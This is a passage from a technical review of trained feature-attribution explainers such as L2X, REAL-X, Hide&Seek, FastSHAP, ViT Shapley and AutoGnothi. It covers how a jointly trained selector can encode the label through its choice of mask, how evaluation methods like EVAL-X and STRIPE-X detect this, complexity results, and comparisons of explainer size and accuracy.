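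$$I(X_S;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log g(Y\mid X_S)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ doesn't depend on either network, so training only has to raise the last term.

A hard choice of features has no useful gradient, so training uses a soft version. L2X adds random noise to the selector's scores and converts them into weights, one of which is usually close to 1 and the rest close to 0. It does this $k$ times, keeps the largest weight for each feature and multiplies the input by these weights. The predictor takes this product as its input, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to increase the probability that the predictor assigns to the target's classes.

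In one test, the target told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7 percent accuracy, and L2X kept 4 of each picture's 49 patches. The target gave the same answer on the masked pictures as on the originals 95.8 percent of the time. This test uses the frozen target to evaluate the selection, as do some of the image explainers in the next section. Unlike the L2X predictor, a frozen target can't learn a code during the selector's training.

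The 2018 paper notes that training can reach the best explanation only if the family of selectors is large enough, and suggests restricting the family to prevent overfitting when the true class probabilities are unknown. But a large selector also creates a problem separate from overfitting.

### A code made of kept features

Suppose a set of photographs shows cats and dogs equally often, the top two corners of every photograph are the same grey, and the selector may keep only one pixel. The selector can identify the animal, then keep the left corner pixel for a cat and the right one for a dog. The predictor only has to learn which corner is not zero. The two networks then reproduce the target's answers perfectly, even though the pixel given as the explanation is the same grey for both animals.

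The grey value is independent of the animal, so its mutual information with the class is zero, yet the predictor's perfect score implies 1 bit. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor outputs the class probabilities given the values of the kept features. That condition fails here because the predictor also uses the selector's choice of which feature to keep.

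If the selector keeps one of $d$ features, it can send $d$ different messages, or $\log_2 d$ bits. For a photograph cut into 196 patches, this is

$$\log_2 196 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

which is enough to name any of 196 classes. Keeping two patches allows 19,110 messages, or 14.2 bits. That is enough to name one of 1,000 classes and add one of 19 levels of confidence.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that some training objectives favour such codes. These objectives train both networks together and penalise the number of kept features. If the input determines the class and there are no more classes than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. The penalty, meant to produce short explanations, leads to this result because the shortest mask that still allows a perfect prediction is a code. The paper proves a similar result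 for uncertain classes, where different masks stand for different sets of probabilities.

They also observed the problem in practice when they trained L2X on pictures of handwritten digits and let it keep only one of each picture's 784 pixels. The selector had three hidden layers and the predictor two, with 200 units in each layer. Both networks learned from the true labels instead of a black box's outputs, but a selector can signal either in the same way. From one pixel, the predictor identified the digit correctly in 96.0 percent of test pictures, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received the whole picture.

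Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that produces a linear model for each input can also encode the answer in that linear model's parameters. The weights $(f(x)/x_1, 0)$ discussed earlier do this, since they reproduce $f(x)$ exactly without explaining it.

### More data and less capacity

The networks reached 96.0 percent accuracy on pictures they had not seen in training. An overfitted pair would have done much worse, so the signalling is not overfitting. More training data would make the selector a better classifier and the code more reliable.

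How well a selector can signal the class depends on its capacity. The predictor only needs a table that lists a class for each kept pixel, so the selector does almost all the computation. By the argument about readouts, a selector that can't compute the class can't signal it perfectly. It can still signal a guess, so weakening the selector reduces the signal gradually. A weaker selector may also fail to find the features that matter. People who train probes on hidden activations face a similar trade-off when they choose a probe's capacity.

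Other codes require very little capacity. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) analyse an example with three independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The class equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$. A complete explanation keeps $c$ and whichever of $a$ and $b$ the class depends on. But a selector can keep $a$ alone when $c=1$ and $b$ alone when $c=0$, and a predictor trained alongside it can infer $c$ from the choice. The explanation then leaves out $c$, although $c$ matters for every input.

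This selector never computes the class, since it only reads $c$. The intended selector must also read $c$, so any capacity limit that rules out the incomplete explanation would also rule out the complete one.

Jethani and colleagues call a feature like $c$ a control-flow feature. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level means that heart imaging is informative about the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. An explanation that shows only the X-ray omits the troponin level that made the X-ray relevant.

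In tests on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, the sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas generated the class, so a correct selector would keep that feature for every input. L2X kept it for 24 to 62 percent of inputs. INVASE, a similar method that lets the number of kept features vary and penalises it, kept it for 38 to 47 percent.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested whether more data helps, using datasets of the same kind. With 10,000 training examples, INVASE found 90, 83 and 90 percent of the important features on the three datasets. With a million, it found 90, 84 and 90 percent. INVASE's omissions in the smaller experiment came almost entirely from the eleventh feature. L2X improved from between 44 and 53 percent to between 83 and 91 percent, so a shortage of data had caused many of its errors. L2X also had less incentive to drop the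 eleventh feature, because it had a fixed allowance of five features and no penalty for using them all. The figures for a million examples come from a single run of each method.

There is less direct evidence about capacity. Jethani and colleagues used the same selector size for every method in their digit experiment, so it doesn't show how small a selector must be before the one-pixel code stops working.

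### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues remove the code by training the predictor separately. For each training example, they randomly keep or drop each feature with equal probability, whatever the input. The choice of features then carries no information about the class, so the predictor has to rely on the values it receives. In the example with the grey corners, the predictor receives the left corner alone equally often for cats and dogs, so it learns to give each class a probability of one half.

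EVAL-X tests a trained selector by applying this predictor to its masks. REAL-X trains a selector to choose features from which such a predictor can identify the class. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. The table shows accuracy on the handwritten digits.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
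| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it isolates the effect of training the predictor separately. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three methods had average ranks between 2.29 and 3.57.

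A predictor trained on random masks has a harder task because it must predict from any subset of features. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network on each one to check EVAL-X. EVAL-X slightly underestimated how well the kept features predicted the class, but REAL-X scored best with both EVAL-X and the separate networks.

Such a check is impossible for 784 pixels. A random mask keeps 392 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor almost never trains on very sparse masks. Part of L2X's low score with EVAL-X may therefore come from the unfamiliar mask. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar masks also explain why REAL-X predicted less accurately in their experiments. REAL-X took 76 seconds on their synthetic data, while L2X took 3. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, 3 to 11 percent of the features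 REAL-X kept were irrelevant, versus 1 to 3 percent for INVASE.

Training a predictor on random masks blocks arbitrary codes, but an expressive selector can still exploit the predictor. Puli and colleagues give the example of a film review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then keep "terrible", because that word in that position more often goes with negative reviews. The predictor then gives the right answer from "terrible", even though the word describes the reviewer's day.

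*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that such explanations can do well on EVAL-X. The researchers built explanations of film-review classifications using nothing from the classifier but its predicted labels. With only 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7 percent of the time, which was above the cutoff for detecting a code. A selector needs enough capacity to work out the label to use this strategy, so its capacity still matters even with random masks.

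### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding in terms of what a mask adds to the values it keeps. Let $x_v$ be the values of the features in a set $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the class $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know $x_v$. For a non-encoding explanation, it almost always holds that

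$$P(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) = P(y \mid x_v)$$

In the three-bit example, suppose the selector keeps $a$, and $a=1$. Based on that value alone, the class is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when $c=1$) and 0.5 (when $c=0$). If we also know that the selector chose $a$, the probability is 0.9. The choice adds information, so the explanation is encoding. Keeping $c$ together with the relevant bit is non-encoding, because $c$ already reveals which bit the selector would choose.

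ROAR is one of several existing tests that miss this case. It removes the features that the explanation selected, retrains a predictor on the rest, and rates the explanation highly if the new predictor does badly. Here the remaining two bits carry no information about the class, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score.

EVAL-X does better, but only when the selector may keep as many features as it needs. Its score is the average log probability that the predictor gives to the correct class:

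| What the selector keeps | EVAL-X score (bits) | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant bit | −0.47 | No |
| The relevant bit only | −0.64 | Yes |
| $a$, always | −0.88 | No |
| $c$, always | −1.00 | No |

The complete explanation scores best. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But if the selector may keep only one feature, it cannot give the complete explanation, and the encoding one scores best.

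REAL-X, which trains the two networks separately, can still give an incomplete explanation if its penalty for keeping features is too high. In the same example, adding $c$ improves the prediction by 0.17 bit, so REAL-X keeps $c$ only if the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.17 bits per feature. When both networks train together, the predictor infers $c$ from the mask, so adding $c$ doesn't improve the prediction and any positive penalty favours leaving it out.

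Puli and colleagues propose another test, STRIPE-X, which builds on a direct measure of encoding, the mutual information between $E_v$ and the class given the kept values, averaged over the explanations the selector produces. The measure is zero exactly when the explanation is non-encoding. It equals 1 bit for the grey corners and 0.15 bit for the selector that leaves out $c$. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment.

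STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. This removes the reward for encoding, whatever the selector's capacity, but it also ranks a mask that always keeps the same irrelevant pixel above an informative mask with a trace of encoding. The measure also has to be estimated from data, by learning how the class relates to the selector's choice once the kept values are known, and a poor estimate could miss subtle encoding.

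### Replacing features instead of blanking them

Ellinson and colleagues compare the solution that people want with the one that joint training rewards. The predictor is meant to use only the values of the kept features, but in L2X and INVASE it receives the whole input with blanks in it, so the selector can also pass it information through the choice of which features to blank out.

Suppose the class depends on a feature $X_i$ only through which of several ranges the feature falls in, such as above or below zero. Start from the intended selector, which always keeps $X_i$, and change it in one way: it drops $X_i$ whenever the value falls in a particular range $A$. Then let the predictor treat a blank in that position as meaning that $X_i$ is in $A$. The predictions are exactly as good as before, but the mask is shorter, so the training loss falls:

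$$\text{loss}_{\text{cheating}} = \text{loss}_{\text{intended}} - \lambda\,P(X_i \in A)$$

The intended solution is therefore not the best one for the training objective. If $A$ is the most common range, the cheating selector omits an important feature for all inputs in that range. For a normally distributed feature, the range contains half of all inputs if the threshold is at zero, and 84 percent if it is one standard deviation above the mean. The argument holds for any number of classes and for numerical outputs. The selector only has to tell whether $X_i$ is in $A$, which may take only one comparison.

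The researchers' remedy, Hide&Seek, trains both networks together but fills gaps with plausible values instead of blanks. For each feature $x_j$, the explainer outputs a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from that feature's values in the training data. A replaced temperature of 18 degrees looks like any other temperature of 18 degrees, so the predictor can't easily tell that the explainer dropped the real one.

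On three synthetic datasets with a threshold at zero, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both correctly marked the threshold feature as important for a median of 100 percent of inputs. INVASE did so for about 51 percent, close to the predicted half, and L2X for about 58 percent. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds and REAL-X in 76. However, Hide&Seek's networks had about 3,000 parameters, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X, so the remedy may not account for all of the difference in speed.

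Hide&Seek is less reliable when features are strongly correlated, because separate random draws can produce unrealistic combinations. Ellinson and colleagues tested it on credit-card records with made-up labels. On one set of labels without a threshold feature, INVASE found every important feature and picked no irrelevant ones. Hide&Seek found 67 percent of the important features, and 26 percent of the features it picked were irrelevant. Results also depend on how the penalty grows during training. When it rose too quickly, the share of important features found on the synthetic data fell from 98 to 38 percent.

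The researchers argue that the selector cannot signal the answer if the mask either fully keeps or fully replaces each feature and the replacements follow the distribution of the dropped features given the kept ones. But their proof treats the set of kept features as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after receiving the input. They acknowledge this problem for another way of drawing replacements, but it applies to their main argument too.

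For example, suppose the input includes 21 fair coin flips that are unrelated to the class. For a cat, the selector keeps the heads and lets the method redraw the tails, and for a dog it does the opposite. On average, three quarters of the coins then show heads for a cat and tails for a dog, so a majority vote recovers the class about 99 percent of the time. This code keeps about ten irrelevant features, so a penalty on kept features discourages it more than a code made of blanks. It could still incur a smaller penalty than the intended mask if the class depends on many features. The selector has to compute the class to use this code, so limiting its capacity would still offer some protection.

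## Image and sequence classifiers explained by copies, side networks and small networks

Many explainers of image and sequence classifiers use the frozen target model as the readout, so there is no second network that could learn a code. Designers still have to choose the explainer's architecture. Some copy the classifier, some attach a small network to it, and others train a separate network with its own design.

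### Starting from a copy of the classifier

*Learning to Explain* (2023) presents LTX, a method whose explainer starts as a copy of the trained classifier. ViT-Base, one such classifier, is a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters that predicts the class from a single summary vector. Its copy has the same layers, but a small network on top turns the vector for each of the 196 image patches into a score between 0 and 1. For ResNet-101, a convolutional network, LTX copies the convolutional layers and adds one layer that outputs a 7-by-7 grid of scores. In both cases, LTX enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph to get a mask $m$.

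The frozen classifier $f$ then receives the masked photograph

$$x^m = m \odot x + (1-m)\,z$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its score, and $z$ is a learned constant that replaces the pixels with low scores. Training changes the explainer and $z$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^m),\,y\big) + 30\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(m)$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, is small when the classifier still assigns the masked photograph to the class $y$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ is small when most scores are near zero. After training on 1,000 photographs, one per class, LTX tunes the explainer for up to 25 more steps on the single photograph it has to explain.

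The table compares LTX with the best other method on each test, for the class the classifier predicted. The other methods mostly compute their maps from attention patterns, gradients or activations.

| Test (scores in percent) | LTX, ViT-Base | Best other | LTX, ResNet-101 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels removed before the class changes, least important first (higher is better) | 64.83 | 54.61 | 61.13 | 55.78 |
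| The same, most important first (lower is better) | 11.19 | 17.03 | 8.65 | 12.31 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 54.40 | 48.96 | 50.52 | 51.50 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 11.07 | 14.20 | 9.24 | 12.15 |

The comparison gives LTX an advantage. While tuning its explainer on a photograph, LTX measured the scores in the first two rows on that photograph and kept the version that did best, whereas the other methods produce only one map. For insertion and deletion, LTX used the version with the best score in the second row. That score involves removing pixels in the same order as the deletion test, so only the insertion results are reasonably independent of the selection. On the insertion test, LTX was well ahead on ViT-Base and slightly behind on ResNet-101.

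*Learning to Explain* suggests that the result on ResNet-101 is weaker because stretching a 7-by-7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels loses too much detail, and that a learned decoder might do better than simple interpolation. The explainer's capacity may therefore have little to do with the weaker result.

Both explainers in these experiments were clones, so the scores are not evidence for or against the paper's claim that the architectures need not match. The scores also reflect both stages of training, so it is unclear how good the copy's maps are before the tuning.

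Tuning gives up much of the speed of an amortized explainer. Each step runs the explainer and the classifier forward and backward, so 25 steps take about as much computation as a hundred or more runs of the classifier. Tuning also makes the explainer's size less relevant. A network with 86 million parameters has far more than it needs to adjust 196 scores for one photograph, and some of the adjustments may exploit weaknesses in the classifier. LTX has an optional penalty on uneven masks that could discourage this, but the researchers left it out of their experiments.

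### Learning Shapley values without reference answers

Shapley values have a precise definition, so an explainer trained to output them has a correct target. It can learn them without anyone computing them in advance. Jethani and colleagues introduced a training loss for this in FastSHAP, and Covert, Kim and Lee adapted it to vision transformers in 2022 as ViT Shapley. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes the procedure.

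A copy of the classifier, the surrogate $g$, first learns to cope with missing patches. It receives a masked photograph and learns to output the class probabilities that the original classifier gives for the whole photograph. The explainer $\varphi$ then learns from the surrogate by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,s}\Big[\Big(g(x_s) - g(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in s}\varphi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a random set of patches, $x_s$ is the photograph with only those patches visible, $x_\varnothing$ is the photograph with none visible, and $g$ is the probability of the class being explained. The scores of the visible patches should add up to the change in probability they cause together, and the scores of all the patches must add up to exactly $g(x) - g(x_\varnothing)$.

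The photograph of the German shepherd shows how this leads to Shapley values. The head alone raised the probability by 0.50, the collar alone by 0.10 and the two together by 0.80. If $h$ and $c$ are the scores of the head and the collar, the explainer has to minimise

$$(0.50 - h)^2 + (0.10 - c)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h + c = 0.80$$

The values 0.50 and 0.10 add up to 0.60, which is 0.20 too low. The best solution adds half of this shortfall to each value, giving $h = 0.60$ and $c = 0.20$, the Shapley values computed earlier.

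With more than two features, the result also depends on how often training draws each set. The probability of drawing a set of $k$ patches out of $d$ must be proportional to $1/\big(k(d-k)\big)$, with all sets of the same size equally likely, so for 196 patches, training draws single patches about 49 times as often as sets of 98.

*Gnothi Seauton* also relates this loss to the error in the explanations. If an explainer's loss is $\Delta$ above the lowest possible value, its average distance from the exact Shapley values is at most

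$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,\Delta}$$

where $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{d-1}$, which is about 5.85 for 196 patches. An excess loss of 0.001 limits the distance to 0.11. The paper presents this as a guarantee that a small explainer can match a fully trained one, but that doesn't follow. The bound takes $\Delta$ as given, and an explainer with too little capacity may never reach a small $\Delta$.

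The bound does support choosing an explainer's size by its loss on held-out photographs, as with noisy targets, because the lowest possible loss is the same for all explainers trained with the same surrogate.

ViT Shapley uses an explainer slightly larger than the classifier it explains. The explainer has three more attention layers than the classifier, and 104.72 million parameters compared with the classifier's 85.81 million.

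### An exact explainer computes the model

Exact Shapley values sum to the model's output minus a baseline. By the earlier recovery argument, an explainer that computes them from the input alone must do nearly all the computation needed to produce the model's output, which is why one might want an explainer of that size.

Parity is a clear example. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if an odd number of the $d$ input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a fair coin flip replaces each absent bit. If even one bit is absent, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $v(S) = \tfrac12$ for every incomplete set $S$. Adding a bit therefore changes the value only if that bit completes the set. Each bit comes last in $1/d$ of all orders, which gives

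$$\varphi_i = \frac{f(x) - \tfrac12}{d}$$

The three bits 1, 0, 0 have parity 1, and each bit gets a score of $\tfrac16$. The bits 1, 1, 0 have parity 0, and each gets $-\tfrac16$. The sign of any one score gives the parity of the whole input, so an explainer that receives only the bits has to compute the parity to get even one score right.

An explainer that also receives $f(x)$ subtracts one half and divides by $d$. It needs no hidden layers, whatever the size of the network that computed $f(x)$. A linear explainer that receives only the bits can do no better than always outputting zero, because the parity of two or more bits is uncorrelated with each bit.

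The argument is weaker for approximate values. With 100 bits, an explainer that always outputs zero is wrong by only 0.005 per bit, and its squared errors add up to only 0.0025, even though it has learned nothing about the parity. If an explainer's scores are at distance $\epsilon$ from the exact ones, their sum can be wrong by up to $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, or $14\epsilon$ for 196 patches. So a small explainer can have a low average error without being able to compute the model.

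Some methods correct the sum afterwards. The amortized explainer in *GRAIL*, for instance, enforces it by projection, which in its simplest form shares the discrepancy equally among the features:

$$\varphi_i \;\leftarrow\; \varphi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(f(x) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_j \varphi_j\Big)$$

This correction requires $f(x)$. If the explainer always outputs zero, the correction produces the exact Shapley values for parity, because every bit has the same Shapley value. For the German shepherd, correcting the same explainer gives the head and the collar 0.40 each instead of 0.60 and 0.20. The sum is right in both cases, so a correct sum is no evidence that the explainer has divided the credit correctly.

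### When the explanation is harder than the model

Knowing $f(x)$ helps little when $f(x)$ is easy to compute, as it is for logistic regression in the hardness result from *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove a related result about classifiers whose input features and outputs are all yes or no. One problem they study is counting how many ways of filling in an input's missing features lead to a yes. If the missing features are fair coin flips, this count divided by the total number of ways to fill them in is $v(S)$, the quantity that appears throughout the Shapley formula.

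Counting the ways to fill in missing features that produce a given output is #P-complete even for a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. With 30 missing binary features, there are about a billion ways to fill them in. The difficult cases involve weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count quickly by adding the features one at a time and tallying how many combinations reach each total.

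The table shows how hard four questions are to answer for three kinds of classifier. A free binary decision diagram generalises a decision tree and never checks the same feature twice on the way to an answer. "Fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the other entries.

| Question about one input | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
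|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer features guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling the gaps lead to a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is at least as hard to answer for networks with hidden layers as for the other models. The second question is harder for decision diagrams than for perceptrons, but the fourth is easier. The computation required therefore depends on the form of the explanation as well as the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues also prove, with a finer measure of complexity, that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

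Like the result for logistic regression, all of these results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't establish how large a network must be to approximate those answers well for ordinary photographs.

### A side network that reads the classifier's features

An explainer can receive much more than $f(x)$. *Gnothi Seauton* proposes AutoGnothi, which attaches a narrow side network to the frozen classifier. The side network has as many blocks as the classifier, and each block receives a compressed version of the corresponding classifier block's output. ViT-Base represents each patch with 768 numbers, while its side network uses 96. Three more layers turn the side network's output into a score for each patch. AutoGnothi uses the same training loss as ViT Shapley but replaces the full-size surrogate with a second side network.

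The table compares the two methods on vision transformer classifiers of four sizes and on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. ImageNette and Pet contain ordinary photographs, and MURA contains X-rays. Parameter counts are in millions, and for AutoGnothi they include only trained parameters.

| Target | Target's parameters | ViT Shapley: parameters | Insertion | Deletion | AutoGnothi: parameters | Insertion | Deletion |
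|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNette | 5.53 | 6.72 | 0.9824 | 0.5243 | 0.15 | 0.9802 | 0.5097 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNette | 21.67 | 26.41 | 0.9828 | 0.6865 | 0.61 | 0.9791 | 0.6667 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNette | 85.81 | 104.72 | 0.9839 | 0.8121 | 2.42 | 0.9874 | 0.7954 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNette | 303.31 | 336.92 | 0.9843 | 0.7646 | 8.24 | 0.9837 | 0.6570 |
| ViT-Base, MURA | 85.80 | 104.69 | 0.9319 | 0.4199 | 7.85 | 0.9292 | 0.4116 |
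| ViT-Base, Pet | 85.83 | 104.80 | 0.9422 | 0.4958 | 2.43 | 0.9384 | 0.4888 |
| BERT-Base, Yelp | 109.48 | 127.79 | 0.9620 | 0.1725 | 17.15 | 0.9588 | 0.1004 |

With ViT-Base on ImageNette, AutoGnothi's side network has about 2 percent as many trainable parameters as the ViT Shapley explainer and does slightly better on both the insertion and deletion tests. AutoGnothi has the better deletion score on all seven targets, but ViT Shapley has the better insertion score on six of them.

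Most of these differences are too small to mean much. For ViT-Base on ImageNette, the deletion scores differ by 0.017, while the scores of individual photographs have standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.23. The insertion test barely separates good maps from bad ones on this dataset, since even random maps score 0.958. The description of the tests also suggests that each method's maps were scored with that method's own surrogate, in which case some of the difference could come from the surrogates. It is safest to conclude that the two explainers are about equally good.

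The side network can be small because it has access to an 85.81-million-parameter classifier that has already processed the photograph, so it can't produce a map unless the classifier runs too. *Gnothi Seauton* did not train a 2.42-million-parameter network on the pixels alone, so its results don't show that such a network would work.

Another of its experiments suggests that the kind of access matters. The researchers froze ViT-Base and trained only an explanation head, which read the features from the last layer. Insertion fell by 0.038 and deletion rose by 0.141, which puts both scores close to those of random maps. The researchers attribute this to the head's small number of trainable parameters. But the head had the same design as ViT Shapley's, which has about 19 million parameters (the ViT Shapley explainer's total minus the classifier's), nearly eight times as many as the whole side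 network. A more likely reason is that the side network reads every layer, while the head reads only the last one, which may have lost much of the detail about individual patches.

The researchers also trained all the weights of one network to predict and explain together. This lowered its accuracy by 4 percent, and its explanations were about as bad as those of the head alone. The training also changes the model, so the explanations describe the new classifier rather than the one people wanted to understand.

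AutoGnothi's side network saves time and memory. Predicting and explaining one photograph took 52.9 milliseconds with AutoGnothi and 94.9 with a separate explainer. Training the explainer on one photograph at a time used 367 megabytes of memory instead of 1,600, mainly because training doesn't have to backpropagate through the frozen classifier.

### A segmentation network that explains classifiers

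People who can't read the target's activations, or don't want to depend on its architecture, can train a separate network on the input. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues did this in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022). Their explainer had to draw a detailed mask for every class, so they used DeepLabV3, a network designed to outline objects, with a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained it from scratch to keep out knowledge from datasets of outlined objects.

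The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{tv}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

The frozen classifier should predict the correct classes from the masked photograph ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$) and be as uncertain as possible about the part the mask hides ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$). The mask should also be small and smooth. Training needs gradients through the classifier, but the trained explainer needs only the photograph.

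In one comparison, Stalder and colleagues kept the explainer's architecture fixed and changed its loss. They could not use the original network from an older method, Real-Time Image Saliency, so they trained their own network with that method's loss. The table shows the average probability of "cat" that a VGG-16 classifier gave to photographs containing cats after each class's mask was applied.

| Mask applied | New loss | Older loss |
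|---|---|---|
| None | 72.78% | 72.78% |
| Cat | 60.55% | 72.62% |
| Dog | 6.33% | 59.21% |
| Car | 6.18% | 36.27% |
| Person | 5.74% | 54.16% |

With the older loss, the classifier still detected a cat after the "dog" mask was supposed to have removed everything except dogs. The new loss nearly eliminated this error. Whether the same network gave specific explanations therefore depended on how it was trained, and a larger network would not necessarily have fixed the error under the older loss.

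Matching the target's architecture didn't help in these experiments. The explainer's backbone had the same architecture as the ResNet-50 classifier, but on photographs from COCO, a dataset with many everyday objects, the explainer did worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which has several times as many parameters. Its masks agreed with human outlines of the objects on 65.3 percent of pixels for ResNet-50 and 69.9 percent for VGG-16, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate.

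Agreement with human outlines is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, though. A classifier may recognise a cat from its head alone. The explainer learned from the photographs' true labels, so it may have learned to find cats regardless of which pixels the classifier used. Some masks did include more than the object, such as the mask for "train", which included the tracks. Masks from other methods also covered the tracks, which suggests that the classifier used them as a cue.

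### A small LSTM that explains a DNA classifier

*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to sequences and used a much smaller explainer. The target model classifies the source organism of a stretch of DNA by superkingdom, phylum and genus. It is based on a DNA language model with 50 million parameters. Each input has 1,500 bases, which the model reads as 250 tokens of six bases each.

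The explainer is an LSTM with two layers of 40 units that reads the tokens in both directions and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each token and class. Its layer sizes imply about 0.8 million parameters if it covers all 1,937 classes, which is less than 2 percent of the target's number. About 84,000 of these are in the LSTM layers, and most of the rest are in the table of token vectors and the output layer.

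Berman and colleagues mask a token by multiplying the vector that represents it, because the token itself is a symbol and can't be multiplied by a number such as 0.25. This shortens the vector but preserves its direction. Their classifier averages the vectors of all tokens at the end, so they apply the mask again just before the averaging. Otherwise, the classifier could still make a confident prediction from a completely masked sequence.

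The table shows the target's accuracy, averaged so that every class counts equally.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Masked sequence | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Masked, scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Opposite mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Opposite mask, rounded | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

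The strong result in the second row came from masks that hid little. The average score was 0.73, and 67 percent of scores were above 0.5. A token with a score of 0.3 looks unimportant in the explanation, but the classifier still receives a scaled-down version of it. Rounding the scores removes such tokens completely, and accuracy on phyla then falls from 95.51 to 52.6 percent. Many low-scoring tokens must therefore have mattered to the prediction, unless the gaps left by removing them disturbed the classifier.

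To test for such a disturbance, the researchers cut the sequences into pieces at the mask's boundaries and classified each piece separately. Average accuracy on phyla was 49.92 percent for pieces marked as relevant and 31.68 percent for the others. These figures are close to the results with rounded masks, so gaps probably don't explain the drop. But a classifier trained on long sequences might do worse on short pieces.

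The opposite masks are a weak control because they leave less of the sequence visible. After rounding, the original masks keep about two thirds of the tokens and the opposite masks about a third, so the original masks would probably preserve more accuracy even if they were placed at random. Scores also tended to be high in the same positions across sequences, which the researchers attribute to how the data were prepared, so a single fixed mask might do fairly well on all sequences. Comparing the LSTM's masks with random and fixed masks that keep the same number of tokens would show how much the LSTM had learned about individual sequences.

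The experiment shows that a very small explainer can learn masks that leave the target's predictions mostly intact. This requires little capacity, by the argument about readouts. The researchers didn't train a larger explainer, so it is unclear whether the LSTM's size limited the quality of its masks or the evidence in DNA is too spread out for a short explanation.

The small network, an LSTM, was faster than LIME once trained. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and producing masks for 103,638 sequences then took 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels. The LSTM would therefore have saved time overall after about 720 sequences at all three levels, or about 2,170 at one.

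### Where trained explainers lose accuracy

*GRAIL* compares a trained explainer with the slower method it replaces. The models being explained classify time series such as heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the explanation divides the credit among regions of the signal that a cardiologist would recognise. The trained explainer uses the FastSHAP loss together with the correction to the sum. The slower method takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and the trained explainer takes about a thousandth of that time.

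*GRAIL* measures faithfulness as the correlation between the regions' scores and the change in the model's output when a plausible alternative replaces each region. On ECG data, this correlation was 0.872 for the slow method and 0.556 for the trained explainer, although the paper's main comparison gives 0.828 for the slow method. The trained explainer did even worse on synthetic signals with little structure. Its scores always added up to the correct total, so it lost accuracy only in how it divided that total among the regions.

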